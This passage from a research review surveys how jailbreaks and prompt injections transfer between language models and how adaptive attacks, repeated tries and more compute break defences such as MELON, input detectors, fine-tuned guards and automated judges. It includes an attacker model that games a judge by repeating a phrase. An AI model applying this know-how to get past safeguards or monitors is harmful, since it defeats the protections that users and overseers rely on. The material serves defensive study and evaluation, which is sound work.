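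| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best string from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| String from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

These success rates were high for strings that nobody had tuned on the targets, but they varied greatly between models. The highest figures came from four tries per request, and PaLM 2 had eight chances to answer each one. Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. They also noticed a sign of overfitting. Over a 500-step search, success on the commercial models rose during the first half and then began to fall, even though the string fitted its source models at least as well as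 before.

### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim on 13 open models. They optimised three strings on each of three groups of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used. For each target model, they measured how much a string raised the attack success rate over that of plain requests, as judged by Llama Guard.

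The average rise was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling 7B, even though the researchers tested the strings on the same 25 requests they had used to optimise them. Some strings worked on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B. The three resistant models had all learned to refuse through preference optimisation, which Meade and colleagues take to include reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Vicuna may have been a poor source of attacks on preference-trained models, so the researchers optimised strings directly on six of these models, singly and in pairs. No string transferred to a Llama 2 model unless it had been optimised on Llama 2. Strings optimised on the 7-billion-parameter version failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa.

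Part of this failure happened before any transfer, because some strings barely worked on the models they were optimised on. Strings optimised on the larger Llama 2 model raised the success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average. Two of the three strings optimised on both sizes together drew no harmful answers from either. These results therefore show that GCG is an unreliable search as well as that its strings are specific to one model. In 2023 Zou and colleagues had reported an 84% success rate on new requests for a string optimised on the smaller Llama 2 model, so the outcome evidently depends a lot on the run and on how researchers score it.

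Models that had learned to refuse from supervised examples alone were far less robust to attacks. Meade and colleagues built one by fine-tuning the unaligned Llama 2 7B on conversations with answers written by Llama 2 7B Chat. Without an attack, it gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks, compared with 1.0% for the preference-trained Starling. But GCG broke it within the first few steps of the search, so it had learned Llama 2 Chat's refusals without its robustness. Strings from other models also worked more often on several of these fine-tuned models. Strings optimised on a fine-tuned model usually worked on new kinds of request, such as hate speech.

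The contrast doesn't prove that preference optimisation protects a model. Meta and Google probably put much more safety work into Llama 2 and Gemma than a few hundred or a few thousand examples can provide. OpenChat 3.5, which had no preference training for safety, also resisted some of the transferred strings. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, and they claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find strings that work on most other models, not that such strings don't exist. They reproduced the success against GPT-3.5 Turbo but saw little against GPT-4. The 2023 figures therefore seem to have been correct for some models and a poor guide to the rest.

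### Overfitting to the source

Lin and colleagues blame the failures on overfitting, arguing that the search tunes the interactions between a string's tokens to one model's weights. To measure how much each part of a prompt mattered, they asked a model to complete a sentence about the user's intent, then deleted the parts of the prompt one at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed.

If the effect depends on exact interactions, rearranging the string should weaken it even on the model it came from. In one example, swapping the two halves of a GCG string cut its share of the influence on Llama 2 7B Chat from 63% to 40%. Swapping the text that PAIR had placed before and after a request cut its share from 67% to 49%. This shows that the attacks are fragile, which fits the theory, but reordering a string doesn't test whether it transfers to another model.

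In transfer tests by Lin and colleagues, GCG strings optimised on Llama 2 7B Chat succeeded on 1.4% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat and 1.7% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, but on more than 90% of requests to Vicuna 13B and a Mixtral model. PAIR's readable prompts succeeded more consistently, on 56% to 86% of requests across six target models. But the researchers counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and the answers to PAIR's prompts averaged only 1.5 to 2.4 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.

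Strings tuned to one Llama 2 model failed on a larger Llama 2 model but worked on Vicuna. Vicuna's weak defences probably explain this difference, which overfitting alone does not. Meade and colleagues had classed Vicuna among the models aligned only by fine-tuning, and almost any disturbance may be enough to break a weak refusal.

### Similar representations

To explain why some jailbreaks transfer, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, propose that a jailbreak works on both models when they represent text in similar ways. They tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, which gives 380 pairs of source and target. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. They measured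 a prompt's strength by its average score on the source model, and counted it as successful on the target if at least one of its ten answers scored 0.5 or higher.

They measured similarity on harmless prompts, so that refusals would not affect it. For each of 10,000 prompts, they listed the 100 others that a model represented most similarly. They then compared two models' lists by dividing the number of shared entries by the total number of distinct entries across both lists. If the lists share 50 of their 100 entries, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

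The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Predictions were never poor for highly similar pairs, though they were also good for some dissimilar pairs. The relationship between similarity and predictability was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. This shows that jailbreaks tend to rank in the same order of effectiveness on similar models, but not that a larger share of jailbreaks transfers between them.

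A second experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect. Angell and colleagues trained a source model to imitate a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with the source's own refusals of harmful ones. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model imitated Gemma 2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning that they shared an average of about 59 neighbours out of 100, up from about 44. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the target, as did GCG strings computed on the imitator. The same happened with two other pairs of models.

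Imitation changes more than this measure of similarity, and the rise in transfer did not closely follow the rise in similarity. Whatever the explanation, an attacker can build a better practice model from a closed model's harmless answers alone, and refusal training does nothing to prevent this. Angell and colleagues conclude that developers need classifiers outside the model.

### Whether the explanations conflict

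Lin et al. and Angell et al. mostly studied different attacks. In Hu et al.'s terms, optimised strings are model-specific and role-play prompts are closer to data-specific, so both explanations can be right.

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared the similarity of models' internal representations with how well GCG strings transferred between them. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1, was +0.91 for models in the same family and −0.34 for models in different families. Three other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. An attacker with an open model and a closed target is usually working across families, where greater similarity went with slightly less transfer.

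This doesn't refute Angell and colleagues, because Wertheizer and colleagues measured similarity on harmful prompts, used only GCG and left out models that didn't fit a family. But similarity can't be the whole explanation. How well the target is defended also matters, and may matter more than similarity when the models come from different developers.

### From stronger models to weaker ones

The target model's defences clearly affect whether prompt injections transfer. After their public contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5, although they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

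Jailbreaks also transfer better from safer models to less safe ones. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that GCG-style strings from a Llama 3.2 model transferred better to a less aligned Qwen model than strings from Qwen did to Llama. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) found the same pattern with readable prompts, about half of which transferred on average.

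Selection explains much of this. If every attack had a single strength and every model a single threshold, any attack strong enough to break Opus 4.5 would break all the weaker models. The actual rates of 44% to 81% are high, but the shortfall from 100% may reflect quirks of individual models and luck, since an attack that worked once may fail when repeated.

The same asymmetry appears in trained attackers. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained attackers to hold jailbreak conversations and found that training against better-defended models produced strategies that generalised more widely. An attacker trained against models from two families at once succeeded on an average of 89.6% of requests to a third family it had not trained against. IHO's attackers, described earlier, also transferred best to robust models when they had trained against another robust model.

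Attackers who practise only on weak open models are therefore at a disadvantage, but a well-defended open model would remove much of that disadvantage. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) showed, using 36 image classifiers, that images altered to fool adversarially trained classifiers fooled other classifiers considerably more often than images altered to fool ordinary ones. The injection results suggest that the same might hold for language models. If it does, a developer who hardens an open model protects that model's users but also helps attackers develop better attacks on other models.

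Defenders can also exploit the asymmetry. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) proposes trying each prompt on a small model first and treating a harmful answer as a warning. The check relies on the small model being easier to break than the model it protects.

### Practising on open models in 2026

Attack strings computed from the gradients of small open models now seem to work poorly against frontier systems. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised GCG injections on Qwen3-4B and kept those that worked on that model. These injections succeeded about a quarter to a third of the time on most other Qwen3 models, including one with 235 billion parameters, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest success rate outside the Qwen3 family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

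*TAO-Attack* (2026), which improves on GCG's search, repeated the 2023 experiment with a string optimised on Vicuna. The string's success rate was 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. The original paper also reported its highest success rate on GPT-3.5, so transferable strings owe much of their reputation to one unusually vulnerable model.

Optimised images transfer no better. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) computed one on a 7-billion-parameter model. With this image, the attack success rate rose from 24% to 26% against GPT-5 and fell from 30% to 20% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers attribute the poor transfer to the difference in size between the source model and the targets, but they lacked the computing power to test a larger source.

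Attacks written in ordinary language transfer better. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, found that its prompts from Vicuna transferred better than GCG's to every target except GPT-3.5, and attributed this to models being trained on similar text. *JailBound* (2026) tuned attacks on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and sent them unchanged to larger commercial models. The attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

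*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took the 40 conversations that had drawn the most harmful answers from gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, and replayed them word for word on other models. It reports high success rates on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Selecting the best attacks favours transfer, though a real attacker would do the same. Developers have since released stronger models than any of these targets, so the exact rates are probably out of date. However, readable prompts have kept their advantage over optimised strings through several generations of models.

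Some attacks are reported to transfer when the new model's answers avoid a refusal but give no real help. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), researchers evolved attacks against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models and replayed them on the others. The attacks drew harmful answers 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the generation they came from, but only 1.4% to 7.9% on the others. Yet on Gemma 3, replayed attacks avoided refusal 44% to 46% of the time, and the first version of the paper reported these non-refusals as successful transfer. The corrected result is discouraging for developers who hope to reuse attacks, because even successive models from one company had mostly different weaknesses.

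An attacker model that rarely succeeds against a new target can still be a useful starting point for further training. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an injection attacker against GPT-5.6 Terra, then tested it on the more robust GPT-5.6 Sol without further training. It succeeded 2.9% of the time on the first attempt and 7.3% of the time within ten attempts. The researchers call this weak, but the attacker had started with similar rates on Terra, 1.9% and 6.1%, and further training there raised its ten-attempt rate to 45.0%. They could not afford to repeat the training on Sol. A company that tests only a transferred attacker, without training it further, may therefore badly underestimate the threat from someone with a larger budget.

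### Reusing attacks as training data

There is much less research on whether attacks made for one model can harden another. Embedding and latent attacks can't themselves be reused this way, because each model has its own internal numbers and a shift computed for one has no fixed meaning in another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) likewise distinguishes attacks on a model's inputs, which can transfer, from attacks on its internal representations, which don't. This limitation matters little, because recomputing the attacks for a new model takes little compute. Developers can reuse the harmful requests and prepared answers from the training without change.

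Adversarial prompts are text, so they can be fed to any language model. In *Adversarial Tuning*, Liu, Xu and Liu (2024) made an early claim that training data built from such prompts transfers between models. They combined GCG-like strings with prompts that a language model had reworded, paired both with safe answers from GPT-4, and reported that the examples improved the defences of several model families. Their tests covered five kinds of attack known by mid-2024.

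Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) test this more directly in *Active Attacks*. Their attacker earns rewards for prompts that draw toxic answers. The researchers periodically train the target to refuse the prompts found so far, then restart the attacker so that it has to look for new ones. They used 1,024 prompts found this way against a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to train larger Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They report that the data worked for those models too.

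The repeated updates seem to have made the data broader. A target trained on these prompts gave harmful answers to 0.07% of attacks from an older method that never updated its target, while a target trained on the older method's prompts gave harmful answers to 31.28% of the new attacks. But the published examples are plain questions, such as how to find someone's home address, rather than disguised jailbreaks. Models probably differ less in which plain questions they classify as harmful than in which disguises work on them, so this is an easy case for transfer.

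Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, come closest to measuring what borrowed data lacks. They took 5,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak, a dataset not built for any one model, and tried each 64 times on Llama 3 8B. More than half never worked. They trained one copy of the model on a random half of the 2,388 that sometimes worked, and another copy on the half that worked most often. They also trained both copies on harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. They repeated the experiment on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

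| Training | Attack success, 8B | Refusals of harmless lookalikes, 8B | Attack success, 3B | Refusals of harmless lookalikes, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Random half | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |
| Most effective half | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |

A shared collection clearly helped both models. Choosing the prompts that each model was worst at resisting removed another 35% to 50% of the remaining successes, but it also made the models refuse many more harmless prompts. The table probably understates the gap between borrowed and model-specific data, because the researchers had already partly tailored the random half by dropping every prompt that never worked on the model. A developer could sensibly keep one large pool of readable attacks and test each new model on it to decide which ones to train on. That takes much less work than finding new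 attacks, but it can't supply attacks that the pool lacks. Attacks that OpenAI's GPT-Red found against one defender often failed on others, which suggests that a strong model would also need some attacks developed specifically against it.

### Defences that carry over

A developer may also be able to reuse a defence on other models. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024) adapts adversarial training to a short text placed before every user's prompt. The method alternates between improving an attack and improving the protective text, without changing the model's weights. The paper reports that the text also protected other models, both open and closed, so even a customer who rents a model could use such a defence.

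Wertheizer and colleagues try instead to stop attacks from transferring from other models. They train a model to represent harmful prompts differently from a second, unchanged model, and use extra losses to preserve the trained model's ordinary behaviour. The method uses 30 harmful prompts and no example attacks, and takes 15 to 30 minutes on one GPU, so a developer could easily repeat it for each new model. They tested it on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. After training, GCG strings from 19 other models succeeded at most 1.1% of the time, compared with 36% for Mistral 7B before training. Circuit breakers also reduced transfer in these tests, but they made 77% of Llama 3's answers to harmless prompts incoherent, which is far worse than their designers had reported.

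The protection was much weaker when the attacker worked on the defended model directly. Embedding attacks succeeded on 40% to 88% of requests to the two largest models. Against Llama 3, an automated attack that rewords requests in ordinary language still succeeded 42% of the time, down from 50% before the defence.

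## What adaptive attacks and more compute do to each defence

Attacks prepared on other models are a fairly weak test of a defence, because nobody has tuned them to it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes prompts against one specific defence. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know how a system works, because designs leak, companies publish them, and a patient attacker can infer much of the rest by trial and error. A defence that works only while its design is secret can fail for every user as soon as someone learns the design.

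MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs an agent once with the user's request and again with a harmless request to summarise the same material, then flags any action the agent takes both times. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested MELON on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. An automated attacker given no information about the defence succeeded 76% of the time, because some of its injections happened to take effect only in the first run. When the researchers gave the attacker the full design, it wrote injections designed to do this and succeeded 95% of the time.

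### Twelve defences retested

The study covered 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose whichever of four kinds of attacker they expected to work best. All four repeatedly propose prompts, score the results, and keep and revise the best ones.

The gradient attack used a version of GCG. The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training, which revised its prompt over five rounds and learned from 32 such sessions per task. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising earlier attempts, using another model's ratings, for up to 800 queries. The human attackers were more than 500 people in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

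The next table shows results for injections against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. The median covers only scenarios where the search succeeded, and the last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Spotlighting marks text the agent should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are detectors that screen text.

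| Defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

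Testing with a fixed attack can greatly understate a model's vulnerability. Without any added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the standard template every time, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the software. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

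### Results for the four approaches

None of the 12 defences relied mainly on human red-team data. The closest are StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which fine-tune a model on a prepared set of injections. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat StruQ in every case, and the search attack raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign from a reported 2% to 96%. A fixed set of human attacks would probably have the same weakness. In the study, human red-teaming worked much better for testing defences than fixed data did for training them.

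Among white-box defences, circuit breakers failed on 100% of the harmful requests. RPO, which uses gradients to write a protective prompt, failed on 98% under the reinforcement-learning attack and 96% under the gradient attack. The researchers did not test R2D2, CAT, latent training or *MixAT*, which recompute their training attacks as the model changes. They consider this the only kind of training that has made image classifiers meaningfully robust, and only against the kind of attack used in training. The IHO results suggest that this training helps language models less than tests with GCG had implied.

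The study also did not test any model trained against an automated attacker like GPT-Red. The closest evidence is from *Climbing the Hill*, whose attacker reached a 45.0% success rate within ten attempts against GPT-5.6 Terra, even though GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks. This kind of training does not stop a new attacker that learns from the finished model either, although the attacker needed a lot of training to reach that rate.

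The outside guards made the search attack only a little harder. PIGuard raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46 and nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. These results may not apply to Anthropic's classifiers, which are larger and process the whole exchange. The search attack also had access to the detectors' confidence scores, which a real attacker would seldom see.

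Guards can still stop many ordinary attempts. In one scenario of the human competition, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%. But against GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the share was 1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it.

### The attacker's budget

*The Attacker Moves Second* assumes an attacker with plenty of computing power because it tests whether a defence works at all, rather than how much effort it takes to break. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) object in *Risk Under Pressure* that real attackers have limited budgets and choose attacks that are worth the effort. Other branches of security measure the work needed to break a system, and on this view a defence succeeds if it makes attacks too much work for the people likely to try them.

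The objection is sound in principle but applies only weakly to these results, because a patient person could type the median number of queries, 13 to 46, into a chat window. The objection applies more strongly to the reinforcement-learning attacks, which used at least 160 tries per task and also required training a model.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation jailbreak attacks needed, in floating-point operations. They compared GCG, PAIR and a set of ready-made jailbreak templates, allowing ten steps per request. Reaching a 50% success rate with GCG took 20 times as much computation on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as on a 0.5-billion-parameter one. With templates it took only 2.8 times as much, so an attacker who could choose the method would face a much smaller increase.

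Even the 20-fold increase in attack compute is a poor measure of how well the larger model resists attack. The compute needed for a GCG step is roughly proportional to the size of the model, and the larger model had 14 times as many parameters. Most of the increase therefore came from the extra compute needed to run the larger model, which its owner needs too.

Later training can also make attacks easier. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested successive versions of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. Template attacks succeeded on 50% of requests against the version with only supervised fine-tuning, 67% against the next version and 90% against the final one. A developer who measured robustness before the last stages of training would have badly overestimated the final model's robustness.

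### How repeated tries add up

If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in *N* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 0.1%, that chance is 63% over 1,000 tries and almost 100% over 10,000. To keep the risk over 1,000 tries below 1%, the defender would have to cut *p* a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) measured this effect with randomly altered copies of each request. Success rates grew much more slowly than the formula predicts for a single value of *p*. They roughly followed a power law,

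−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

where ASR is the share of requests broken within *N* tries, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. Suppose that 10 tries break 20% of requests and 1,000 tries break 50%. The power law through those two points predicts about 63% at 10,000 tries. If every request had the same chance per try, 50% at 1,000 tries would imply 99.9% at 10,000.

The growth is slower because requests differ in difficulty. If half of all requests have a 1% chance of being broken on each try and the other half have a 0.01% chance, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries per request will break nearly all of the easy half and about 10% of the hard half, or 55% overall. If every request had the average chance of about 0.5%, the attacker would break 99%. After 1,000 tries, further progress depends on the hard requests.

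The 2024 study used the power law to forecast success rates from a tenth of the samples. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the results follow a clean power law, and attributes a reported speed-up in growth at large *N* to the limited size of the datasets. The dispute matters when using a short test to predict what a determined attacker could do, because the answer depends on the hardest requests, and a short test contains few successes on those.

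The formula also assumes that each try is a new chance to succeed. If an attacker sends the same prompt to a model that always gives the same answer, 1,000 tries are no more likely to succeed than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that variation between tries has to come from the prompts, the model or the defence, and recommends reporting how many different answers the tries produced.

An attacker that learns between tries can do better than one that makes each try independently. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter attacker 120 tries per request. With its weights fixed, the attacker broke 55.9% of requests on average across four target models and three ways of writing prompts. When the researchers updated its weights after each batch of replies, it broke 72.4% with the same number of tries.

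Even a long run of failures may be weak evidence of how a better attacker would do. No successes in 3,000 independent tries would normally suggest that *p*, the success rate on a single try, is below about 0.1%. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, chose requests on which an attacker had failed in thousands of tries, then trained attackers in stages of increasing difficulty. After training, average success rates on a single try ranged from under 1% to 61%. The method needs the target's weights, so an outsider could not apply it directly to a closed model. The results still show that *p* depends on the attacker as well as the target.

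### Which side gains more from compute

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* compares what attackers and defenders gain when both use more compute. Most of its tests used classifiers, such as spam filters, built from language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. An attack on film-review classifiers fooled the smallest model nearly always and the largest less than 20% of the time, but on spam, one model was easier to fool than one a fiftieth of its size.

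Adversarial training against GCG brought the attack success rate below 5% at every model size. The researchers then measured how much compute an attacker needed to maintain a 2% success rate as the defender trained for longer. Each time the defender doubled its training compute, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute to keep up. For example, if attack compute grew as the 0.6th power of training compute, ten times as much training would require only about four times as much attack compute.

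This is less bad for defenders than it looks, because a defender trains the model once, while the attacker in these tests had to run a new search for every message. Attacking larger models also took more computation for a given amount of defensive training. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than the training that protects it. Training on embedding or latent attacks instead of GCG might also help the defender.

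More compute did not make the defence cover all attacks. Models trained against adversarial strings at the end of a prompt gained some protection when the string appeared slightly earlier, and larger models gained more. No model reliably resisted strings at the start of the prompt, even though they came from the same algorithm as the training strings.

For attacks in ordinary language, the attacker's skill may matter more than the amount of compute it uses. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, allowing up to 25 tries per request. The researchers removed the refusal training from 22 open models so that these models would act as attackers. More capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker.

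They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A score *s* becomes log(*s*/(1 − *s*)), and the capability gap *δ* is the attacker's value minus the target's. Their median curve is

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1.73*δ* − 0.79)))

Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human red-teamer scores 89.8%. The curve then predicts a 64% success rate against a target that scores 80%, 31% against one that also scores 89.8%, and 11% against one that scores 95%. They conclude that people will become less effective attackers as models improve, and that each new open model puts older systems at greater risk.

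The forecast assumes that general knowledge is a good measure of attacking skill, which is often untrue of attackers with special training. The 14-billion-parameter attacker from the AdvGRPO experiments succeeded on at least 90% of requests to GPT-4.1, a much more capable model. The 7-billion-parameter attackers in *Red-TTT* reached success rates of 44% to 76.5% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. AI agents can now improve the attack algorithm as well as the prompts. GPT-Red, for instance, writes its own programs to generate and test variations.

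A model's capability also does not fully determine how well it resists attacks. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their capability scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. A developer's effort can evidently outweigh a large gap in capability, but later Llama models lost this advantage, so the benefit does not automatically carry over to new models.

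### Longer reasoning as a defence

A defender can also use more compute when the model answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* by letting OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without adversarial training. The attack success rate usually fell towards zero on tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with a misleading instruction inserted, and when the model read a web page containing injected commands. Unlike most defences, longer reasoning also tends to improve performance on ordinary tasks.

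Longer reasoning helped much less with harmful requests. An automated attacker that could revise its prompts usually succeeded within a few tries, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request, so answering it no longer broke OpenAI's policies, but the judge still compared the answer with the original request.

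In a more direct test, forty human red-teamers attacked the model without knowing how long it was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, around 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Doubling an attacker's work is useful, but the gain is small compared with the hundredfold reduction in *p* that a defender would need to hold out against 1,000 tries.

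Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, also found that more reasoning helped open models resist prompt injections but did not make them refuse more harmful requests. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from resisting about 35% of injections to resisting about 75%. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every limit.

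Longer reasoning can even add risk if the attacker can read it, because the model has more chances to write something it should not. When Wu and colleagues counted harmful text in the reasoning as a failure, one 14-billion-parameter model's resistance to injections fell from about 90% to below 20% over the same range. The risk depends on the attacker's goal, since an injection that appears only in the reasoning may never lead to an action.

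Work from 2026 suggests that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. *RAPO* (2026) found that models spent a larger share of their reasoning on safety when they refused than when a jailbreak succeeded, and that this share shrank as attacks became more complex. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that attacks on DeepSeek-R1 models worked less often with shortened reasoning, and least often with reasoning switched off. These models may have used the extra reasoning to work out how to comply.

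Reasoning may therefore work best combined with other training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, for instance from adversarial training. If so, longer reasoning can't make up for weak safety training.

### Query limits and account bans

The calculations for repeated tries leave out the provider's ability to watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded closed models partly because harmful queries frequently led to account suspensions. OpenAI had also suspended the IHO researchers' account.

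Even an imperfect monitor can change the odds considerably. Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the account banned. The chance of success before a ban is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

compared with 63% for 1,000 tries without bans. An attacker would need eight accounts for better than even odds. A provider that makes new accounts hard to open can therefore gain a lot of protection without making the model any more robust.

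This protection does nothing for open-weight models, and attackers can practise on those before they target a company's model. It also works poorly against injections hidden in web pages or emails, because the account that receives them belongs to the victim and the provider has no attacker's account to ban. However, the attacker may not learn whether each injection worked, which makes it harder to adapt.

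A ban after dozens of suspicious requests comes too late to stop an attack that needs only 13. Researchers who test without query limits overstate the danger from a casual user of a closed service, but probably not from someone with many accounts or a good model to practise on.

### Errors made by judges

Many of these success rates come from automated judges, which attackers can learn to exploit. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score against StruQ by repeating a phrase many times, which worked because language models tend to echo repeated text. The researchers therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand. In their injection tests, they also measured what the agent did rather than whether its answer seemed harmful, so judges' errors are unlikely to explain the main results.

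Comparisons between jailbreak defences are more vulnerable to judge errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges that did little better than chance on hard cases were also more accurate on some models' answers than on others'. For plain harmful requests, one widely used judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 58% on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

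A judge that makes different errors on different models can reverse a ranking. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The same could happen with defences. Suppose an attacker with 1,000 tries per request truly breaks each of two defended models on 10% of requests. If the judge wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless answers from one model as harmful and 0.1% from the other, the measured success rates will be about 19% and 67%. The second defence will look more than three times worse, although the two are equally good.

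Adding more judges did not solve the problem. The judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong, perhaps because they had learned similar habits. Restricting the test to the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy from under 60% to 70%, but a benchmark of easy cases may leave out subtler harms.

Collecting several flagged answers per request, instead of stopping at the first, helped more. Human labels also have limits. The labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked, so they measured willingness to help rather than danger. A developer comparing two defences should still have people read a sample of flagged answers from each, as the IHO researchers did for some of their targets.
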